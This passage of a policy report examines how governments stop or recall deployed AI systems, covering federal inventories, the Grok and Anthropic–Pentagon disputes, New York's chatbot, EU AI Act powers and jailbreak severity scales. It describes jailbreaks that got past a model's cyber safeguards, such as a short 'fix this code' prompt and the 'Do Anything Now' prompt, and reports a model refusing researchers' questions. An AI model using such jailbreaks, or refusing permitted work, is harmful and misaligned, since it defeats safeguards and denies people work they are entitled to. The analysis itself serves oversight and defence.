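FedScoop contacted 28 agencies around the deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published updates. Justice and Homeland Security account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%, and many of theirs involve law enforcement. A budget dispute had partly shut down Homeland Security for more than 50 days, which may explain some of the delay, although the department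 had known about the deadline for a year. It published its update in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

Agencies had several ways to deal with a use that did not comply, and the FedScoop reports include an example of each:

| Response | What M-25-21 requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the safeguards | All seven practices | Veterans Affairs filled in the entries for 90 deployed uses |
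| Waive a safeguard | A written finding by the chief AI officer, reviewed every year | The Department of Energy waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos |
| Decide that the use is not high-impact | A written determination, with a published summary | Energy removed the label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot |
| Return it to a pilot | Limited scale and duration, and the chief AI officer's approval | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved back a licence-plate tool in operation since September 2025 |
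| Stop | Safe discontinuation | ICE retired a tool that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond |

The table doesn't show why agencies made these changes. ICE, for instance, may have retired its scoring tool because it did not work well. But waivers were very rare, and Energy had not classed the Los Alamos tool as high-impact. An agency has less reason to seek a waiver, which must be reviewed yearly, if it can relabel the system instead.

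Relabelling can be honest, since an office assistant that summarises emails is probably not the principal basis for any decision. Other changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not list as high-impact in 2025. Nine of them were in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

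In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings calls that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to establish. If a caseworker sees a risk score next to an applicant's name, it is hard to tell how much the score influenced the decision, perhaps even for the caseworker. A broader test would impose safeguards on more trivial uses, but it would leave agencies less room to argue about whether the safeguards apply.

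The government's personnel office applied the narrower test to hiring in August 2026. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that the office generally does not consider AI summaries of applications high-impact if an official independently reviews the underlying records. If the official simply approves the AI's output, the use is high-impact. The distinction is sensible, but the office's memo also sets a target of cutting the average hiring time to 80 days. At five minutes per application, an official would need more than 33 hours to review 400 of them, and would be strongly tempted to accept the summaries instead.

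Outsiders who object to a government's use of a system often can't stop it. ICE's face-recognition app, Mobile Fortify, lets agents photograph people to identify them. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using it, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In November, a coalition objected in a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) that ICE had not made a privacy assessment specific to the app. FedScoop reported that ICE was still using Mobile Fortify in January while it worked on the app's impact assessment and monitoring. M-25-21 allowed this until April.

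### Grok

The federal government has also kept using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, despite serious public failures. In July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and Musk said it had been too compliant with users' prompts. That September, a government-wide deal made Grok available to federal agencies for 42 cents each. Around the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop this, and authorities in several countries opened inquiries.

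*The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, by Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that agencies had to suspend Grok until they had completed a full safety review. Branch points out that approving a system once does not justify keeping it after new evidence of risk appears. More than 30 organisations had warned the White House about Grok months before the images appeared. xAI said it had added safeguards, but independent tests still found the problem on Grok's own website and app. Branch also argues that a suspension would need no new law and would not presume wrongdoing.

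This is more convincing as policy than as a reading of M-25-21. The duty to stop applies to particular high-impact uses, so an agency that used Grok only to summarise its own reports might have no such duty. A failure in a public image generator also doesn't show that the same model is unsafe for every government task. But agencies had plenty of substitutes. An OMB official said that over three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. A temporary suspension would therefore have caused most of them little disruption, so it required less evidence than a more disruptive precaution would.

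Branch rejects the defence that every language model has flaws, and he is right that a competitor's faults do not excuse xAI's. But an agency choosing a replacement still has to compare the models, because the new one may fail in the same way.

The Defense Department expanded its use of Grok instead of suspending it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would add Grok to its networks, as part of a plan to put leading AI models on all of them, classified and unclassified. He presented this as a way to adopt AI faster, and said he wanted military AI without ideological limits on lawful uses. In February, Axios reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. M-25-21 exempts national security systems, so it would not have required the department to test Grok before using it there.

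### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic refused similar terms. The department had used Claude since March 2025 under a special usage policy, and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July. In September, it began insisting that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

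Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current frontier AI models too unreliable to control them. In a public statement in February 2026, Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he offered to work with the department on making the technology more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance didn't depend on reliability, because even a system that worked perfectly could violate people's rights.

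The department said that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier could not dictate its operational decisions. It also worried about Claude's reliability. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Whether a system is robust depends partly on whose intentions it is supposed to follow. Anthropic worried that an autonomous weapon might attack the wrong target, while the department worried that Claude might refuse a lawful order.

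In principle, the department could have compromised by keeping Claude for planning and analysis, with people making the decisions, and using other software wherever a refusal might be dangerous. Officials would still have had to trust Anthropic not to interpret its two restrictions more broadly than they did.

Instead, Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline in late February and threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use a Korean War-era law to force it to cooperate. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

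The courts reached different conclusions about the two designations:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down the designation and permanently blocked it | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" who might compromise a system | "Any person", whether or not they mean harm |
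| Was it retaliation? | Yes, for Anthropic's public statements | No, the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The Washington court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. The government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also decided that the department's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation had made no difference. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

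Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, and it interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He bases this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in the executive's favor. The second designation remains in force until a court or the department changes it.

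The department took months to stop using a product it considered a security risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the department set itself a deadline of 30 September, almost seven months after the designation. In September, the department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and identifying targets. A gradual withdrawal may have been the safest choice if military staff depended on Claude, but it fits poorly with Hegseth's finding that nothing less drastic than an immediate designation was reasonably available.

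The dispute also gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do. xAI accepted any lawful use and gained access to classified systems, while Anthropic said its models were not ready for one use and lost its place. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that argument, but suppliers will probably disclose fewer limits to a buyer that punishes them for doing so.

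### New York City's business chatbot

New York City officials kept a much simpler system online after reporters showed that it told businesses they could break the law. In October 2023, Mayor Eric Adams launched a chatbot on the city's MyCity website that used Microsoft's AI service to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation, reported that the chatbot had said landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city.

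The harm could reach people who had never used the chatbot, such as a tenant whom a landlord turned away. Adams admitted some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He argued that new technology has to be used in the real world to work out its problems, and that only fearful people would abandon it. The city strengthened its warnings that answers might be wrong, and Microsoft said it was working with the city to make the answers more accurate. Days after the report, the Associated Press found that the chatbot was still giving false answers.

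Adams's argument, like Gans's case for faster adoption, applies better to undiscovered failures than to reported ones. The city could have turned off the chatbot's written answers and offered links to official pages while its lawyers checked a list of common questions. The warnings were a weak substitute, because a shop owner who needs the chatbot's help with employment law usually doesn't know enough to spot a wrong answer.

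The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026, Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to help close a gap in the city's budget. He called it functionally unusable and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The evidence of bad advice had been public since March 2024, but the decision came only after the city had a new mayor and needed to save money.

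### The reasons officials give for continuing

Officials who defend a doubtful system often say that people would lose a service without it. The strength of this argument depends on what people would use instead. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review results from colonoscopies and breast examinations. Switching off a tool like that could lead doctors to miss some cancers, even if the tool sometimes makes mistakes. New York's business owners would have lost much less if their city had switched off its system, because they could still have read the city's website or phoned its helpline.

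Another common reason given for keeping a system is that a better version is coming. Adams promised improvements to the chatbot, and xAI said that it had fixed Grok's safeguards. A future repair does not make the current version safer, even if the promise is sincere. The prospect of a repair can strengthen the case for a pause, because people would have to do without the system only briefly. An agency could accept a vendor's promise on condition that the new version passes a stated test by a stated date, and suspend the affected feature until then.

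Money already spent is a poor reason to keep using a system, though it may sway officials. Suppose a city has spent $500,000 on a chatbot, and another year would cost $100,000 and produce benefits worth $60,000 after subtracting the harm from wrong answers. Continuing would lose $40,000, however much the city had already spent. Economists call the $500,000 a sunk cost because no decision can recover it. Sunk costs can't explain every case, however. Grok cost 42 cents per agency, so few departments could have kept it to avoid wasting the purchase price.

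Embarrassment may matter more. Adams had launched the chatbot himself and would have had to admit a failure, while Mamdani could criticise it without hurting his own reputation. We can't be sure this is why one mayor kept it and the other did not, since Mamdani also had a budget gap to close. But the risk of embarrassment is a good reason not to leave the decision solely to the person who championed the system. M-25-21 only partly avoids this problem. Its independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency and can't veto its use.

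Reporters, senators and advocacy groups gave specific warnings in these cases, and officials were free to ignore them. Publishing the inventories has made warnings somewhat harder to ignore, because outsiders can now see when an agency changes a label or deletes an entry. Outsiders still learn little about decisions to stop using a system. The Labor Department, for example, did not tell FedScoop which uses it had paused or discontinued, so other agencies can't check whether they are running the same tools.

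## What legal powers exist to stop or recall a deployed system?

Officials need legal authority to make a developer withdraw an AI system, and they can ignore a warning about a system unless a law obliges them to act. A European Union law explicitly allows authorities to take AI systems out of use, though some of its main duties do not apply yet. The United States has no federal law written for this purpose, but its government used an export law to force Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

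### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside many of them. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or control safety functions in machinery.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The article sets no maximum error rate, so a provider and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether a single jailbreak shows a breach.

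Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the system away from customers who already have it. Having "reason to think" requires much less evidence than proof. Suppose a company that sells a hiring tool receives a credible report that hidden text in a CV makes the tool rank that applicant first. The company could not wait for an employer to complain before acting, but it could choose to patch the tool rather than recall it.

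If the provider does too little, national authorities can step in under Article 79. An authority with sufficient reason to consider a system risky evaluates it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider does not comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other EU countries must follow unless one of them or the European Commission, the EU's executive, objects within three months. The authority must give its reasons and normally hear the provider first, although it can postpone the hearing in an emergency.

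Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, an authority can demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people, so passing the required tests doesn't guarantee that a system can stay in use.

For now, authorities have little to enforce with these powers over high-risk systems, because the EU postponed the duties in Articles 15 and 20 until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Authorities have had the Article 79 procedure since 2 August 2026, but until the postponed duties apply, they can use it only to enforce other parts of the act, such as its ban on certain manipulative systems.

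The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on the same day. It can demand documents from a developer, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also open talks first and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

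As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of the Commission using Article 93 to restrict a model. But European authorities have acted against chatbots under an older law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The authority could move quickly because its case was mainly about privacy and did not require it to establish how the model behaved under attack.

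### The executive order of 2 June

American regulators can stop some uses of AI under general laws. In a 2023 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, for example, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. But no federal agency has general power to approve or recall AI models.

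President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 did not create a legal power to stop or recall a deployed AI system. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order has no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release.

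The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that secrecy may prevent developers from knowing in advance whether a model meets the threshold. It also expects that companies could come to feel obliged to join a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners later that month is consistent with this expectation.

The government nearly adopted a longer review. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House appeared ready to sign an almost identical order in late May, then abruptly postponed it. One of the few changes was to the length of early access. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The 30 days in the signed order is enough time to try many jailbreaks, but probably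 not to learn how a model behaves in months of ordinary work.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. The order does not require agencies to publish the framework, and the tests are classified, so outsiders have had little way to judge whether the agencies finished it or how well it works.

### Export controls as a recall order

Section 3 of the order contains a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable 5. The two are legally compatible because the disclaimer limits only Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

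One of those laws is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department restrict exports for national security reasons. Under its regulations, officials can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter. One ground is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services, which matches what Reuters reported about the letter to Anthropic. Wilful violations can lead to a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison, so a company has good reason to comply with a letter before challenging it.

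The law gave officials no power to stop Americans from using the model in the United States. The order worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not reliably separate American users from foreign ones. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. Export controls also do little to control a model with published weights, because the rules generally exempt technology that is already public.

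It is uncertain whether the law covers hosted models. Customers of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights, and in 2009 the department advised that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export rules. The government could still argue that an answer explaining how to exploit a software flaw is itself controlled technology. The controls ended within three weeks, apparently without a court ruling on the question.

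Such an order lacks most of the protections in the AI Act. The department does not have to publish its reasons or hear the company before acting. Congress exempted export controls from the usual federal rules on hearings and the usual right to have a court review an agency's decision. A company can appeal to the under secretary who oversees export controls, but the order normally stays in force during the appeal. The company can still sue, arguing that the order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, though a developer losing customers every day may not want to wait for a judgment.

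Withholding reasons and hearings makes some sense for exports, since publishing the reasons could reveal intelligence, and a hearing could give a foreign buyer time to obtain the goods. Those concerns were weaker in Anthropic's case. Officials could have given the company a confidential explanation and a prompt hearing after the model went offline.

### What states can do

California and New York require developers to disclose safety information but do not let officials order a frontier model offline. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying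 a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped that ban.

Since August 2025, Illinois has banned anyone from offering therapy conducted by AI, although licensed therapists can use AI for supporting tasks. Such a ban can take a product off the market without any dispute about its robustness, but it would also exclude a system shown to be safe.

### The White House accord

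On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised to monitor their models, including for unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor would also assess the controls, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

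These promises could improve a company's own decisions. But the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could choose a lenient auditor. The promises, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, also do not settle whether a faulty model should stay online while the company repairs it. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

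InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that one company's retreat from its voluntary promises is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic, which he heads, had dropped a major pledge seven months before signing the accord.

### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic had asked for binding rules before the Fable 5 order. On 10 June, Amodei called for mandatory testing, which the executive order lacked, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations. The government blocked Anthropic's models by other means two days after Amodei's call.

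In October, Politico obtained a narrower draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

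Amodei's essay of 30 November went further, proposing that government agencies or testers they license examine every frontier model. It also proposed "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security have not improved to match. Under a clearly defined procedure, authorities could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is voluntarily trying this with a 14-day wait.

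| Proposal | When the government could act | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Significant risk of catastrophe involving biology, cyber attacks, loss of control or automated AI research | The government | Overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill led by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte | When a model is risky | The government | Overrides some |
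| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Overrides some |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards that lag behind a model's capabilities | The authorities, under a defined procedure | Sets a minimum that states can exceed in most areas |

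The October draft would rarely apply to the failures that have occurred so far. It covers only harm from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's control. Bot Mutiny notes that none of the hacking incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer appears to have caused close to $1 billion in damage. Amazon's findings about Fable 5 would probably not have met the standard either, because other models gave the same results. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

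The word "imminent" could also exclude serious but uncertain dangers. Suppose evaluators think there is a 5% chance that a model will enable a cyber attack causing $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, more than three times the $30 million cost of a two-week withdrawal in the earlier invented example. A judge might still rule that a 5% chance is too low for the danger to be imminent.

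The November proposal is better suited to systems whose robustness is unverified. Authorities could act because a developer had failed to show that its safeguards met the required standard, without first having to predict a disaster. This would shift much of the burden of proof to the developer. It would also give officials more chances to make mistakes, because someone would have to write the standard and decide whether the evidence meets it.

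### Objections to a blocking power

A government could use the power to block AI systems against companies it dislikes. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Dario Amodei writes at length about making AI safe but does not explain who would keep the regulator in check, according to Freedom Bunker. This concern is hard to dismiss because two courts have disagreed about whether the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic. In June, Amodei had proposed limiting the power to four risks and adding protections against political favouritism, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026).

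Officials can already use export controls with few checks, so rejecting a new law would not remove the danger of misuse. A new law would reduce that danger only if it also stopped officials from using export controls this way. Anthropic's October draft attempts this by barring every federal body except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and by requiring the department to go through a judge. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, so this need not be slow. The clause would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June, so the company has a direct interest in it.

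Others suspect that large developers want rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's June framework partly addresses this concern by covering only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A start-up below those limits would have no new duties. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan commentary, objects instead that the outside evaluators would come from organisations tied to Anthropic's founders and funders. It exaggerates in describing the whole network as under their control, but evaluators' independence is a real problem in a small field where many experts know one another.

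Letting developers pay their evaluators makes the problem worse. The October draft would allow this, provided that the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that found serious faults would still have reason to worry about not being hired again. Regulators could avoid this by assigning evaluators themselves. In an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Those auditors were about 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. They also knew that others would recheck some of their readings, so random assignment may not explain the whole difference.

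A regulator also needs staff who can tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Without them, it might block a safe model after an alarming report, or leave a dangerous one running because the developer's explanation sounded plausible. Even the FAA, which has many engineers, relied on a doubtful assumption about pilots in the 737 MAX case. Licensed testers could supply some of this expertise, as Amodei suggests, but officials would still need enough of their own to challenge the testers' conclusions. The NSA has specialists in cyber attacks, though a judge or an outside scientist may not be able to examine its classified findings.

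Some lawmakers think blocking individual models would not be enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Trump, by contrast, has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a separate safety bill, but Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want a larger government role in reviewing models. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could pass a bill, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

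## How can a newly reported failure be graded and answered in proportion?

Officials who can stop a model still have to decide whether a particular failure is serious enough to justify stopping it. When they learned in June 2026 that Amazon had found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, they and Anthropic had no common scale for judging how serious it was. In early July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners.

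### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. To find the level, testers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, such as vulnerability scanners. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
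- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

Capability gain depends on skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on skill in using language models. For example, a prompt that anyone could paste into a chatbot would score high for ease of weaponization, but low for capability gain if it produced only the kind of attack that students practise in their first month. Capability gain also falls if much of the output is wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the parts that work.

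If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find. Otherwise, testers add the four scores, and the total sets a provisional level. The highest totals fall into CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a harmless example of a database attack taken from common tutorials, rated CJS-0.

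Testers may raise the level if they think the total is too low for the danger, but they may never lower it. They might raise it because a jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, because it will take a long time to patch, or because attackers could combine it with another open jailbreak.

### The same output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free logging component that an enormous number of programs use. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. If a jailbroken model had found this flaw in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the grade would fall to CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the capability gain would be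 zero.

Grades therefore need dates. Testers can presumably recalculate an old total when tools improve, since the rule against lowering a level applies to the calculated score, not to last year's result. A grade could also rise if attackers' main alternative is a competitor's poorly protected model and the competitor repairs it, because a jailbreak that used to add nothing may then become valuable.

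### Two similar schemes

Ben Hayum of the think tank CNAS had proposed four axes of his own on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts in one field or across several fields. The "Do Anything Now" prompt from ChatGPT's early days was universal because users could attach it to almost any forbidden request. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or the whole of an agent's long task. Unlocks are the capabilities or information a jailbreak releases, which count as minor if they are already available elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

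Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, although a real cyber attack usually takes many steps. UK AISI's testers, for example, deepened their jailbreak of Fable 5 over several days by extending it from single exchanges to agent tasks.

Hayum gives no scores and no formula. This avoids false precision, but two officials could read the same findings and reach different conclusions.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Kumari reports in *Explained*. OpenAI's membership matters because Anthropic had not named it as a partner in the draft. Testers score each of four factors from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is taking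 comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

| What testers judge | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Hayum, June 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works on | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope |
| Whether it lasts through a long task | No separate axis | Depth | No separate factor |
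| How easy it is to use | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery |
| How they reach a result | Add the scores; judgement can only raise the level | Overall judgement | Add the scores, with capability gain limiting the result in both directions |

### Grading Amazon's finding

Neither side has published a grade for the finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal, but the axes can be applied to what each side said about it.

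The two sides disagreed most about capability gain. Anthropic found that older models could identify the same flaws and reproduce the one exploit, which means a score of 0 and a grade of CJS-0. Officials thought the jailbreak could let users operate a cyberweapon, which implies a score near the top. In Hayum's scheme, this is a dispute about unlocks.

Breadth was less contentious. It scores above 0 because the technique worked on several flaws, but Amazon showed it working on only one kind of task. Ease of weaponization is somewhere in the middle, because the prompt was three words long but Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the repairs into test scripts. Those manual steps, as described in the published accounts, also suggest little depth.

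The draft's discoverability scale is flawed because one technique can qualify for both the full score and 0. Anthropic gives the full score to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, and 0 to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. "Fix this code" fit both descriptions in early June, because programmers type such requests every day but Amazon had told only a few people that this one got past the safeguards. Once newspapers had printed the phrase, the full score was clearly right.

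Even if both sides had agreed on breadth, ease and discoverability, Anthropic's score of 0 for capability gain would have ended the scoring at CJS-0, while the officials' view would have led to a much higher level. The scale could not have settled the dispute in June, but both sides would have known from it which test to run.

That test would compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with weaker models and with Mythos 5, which stands in for a version of Fable 5 without safeguards. In the Forum's framework, a capability gain of 0 means the jailbroken model does no better than existing tools, and 3 means it does about as well as a model without safeguards. Suppose the weaker models solve 20 of 100 hard tasks and Mythos 5 solves 80. If the jailbroken Fable 5 solves 30, the jailbreak has closed one-sixth of the gap between them, and if it solves 75, the jailbreak has closed almost all of it.

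A jailbreak can be graded CJS-0 and still show that Fable 5's safeguards failed. Anthropic's list of what its cyber classifiers should block, published alongside the scale, includes developing exploits. By that standard, the single exploit in Amazon's report got past a limit that Anthropic meant to enforce, even though a much weaker model could have written the same code. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor at most, but notes that Techzine has few of the details.

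### The rising baseline

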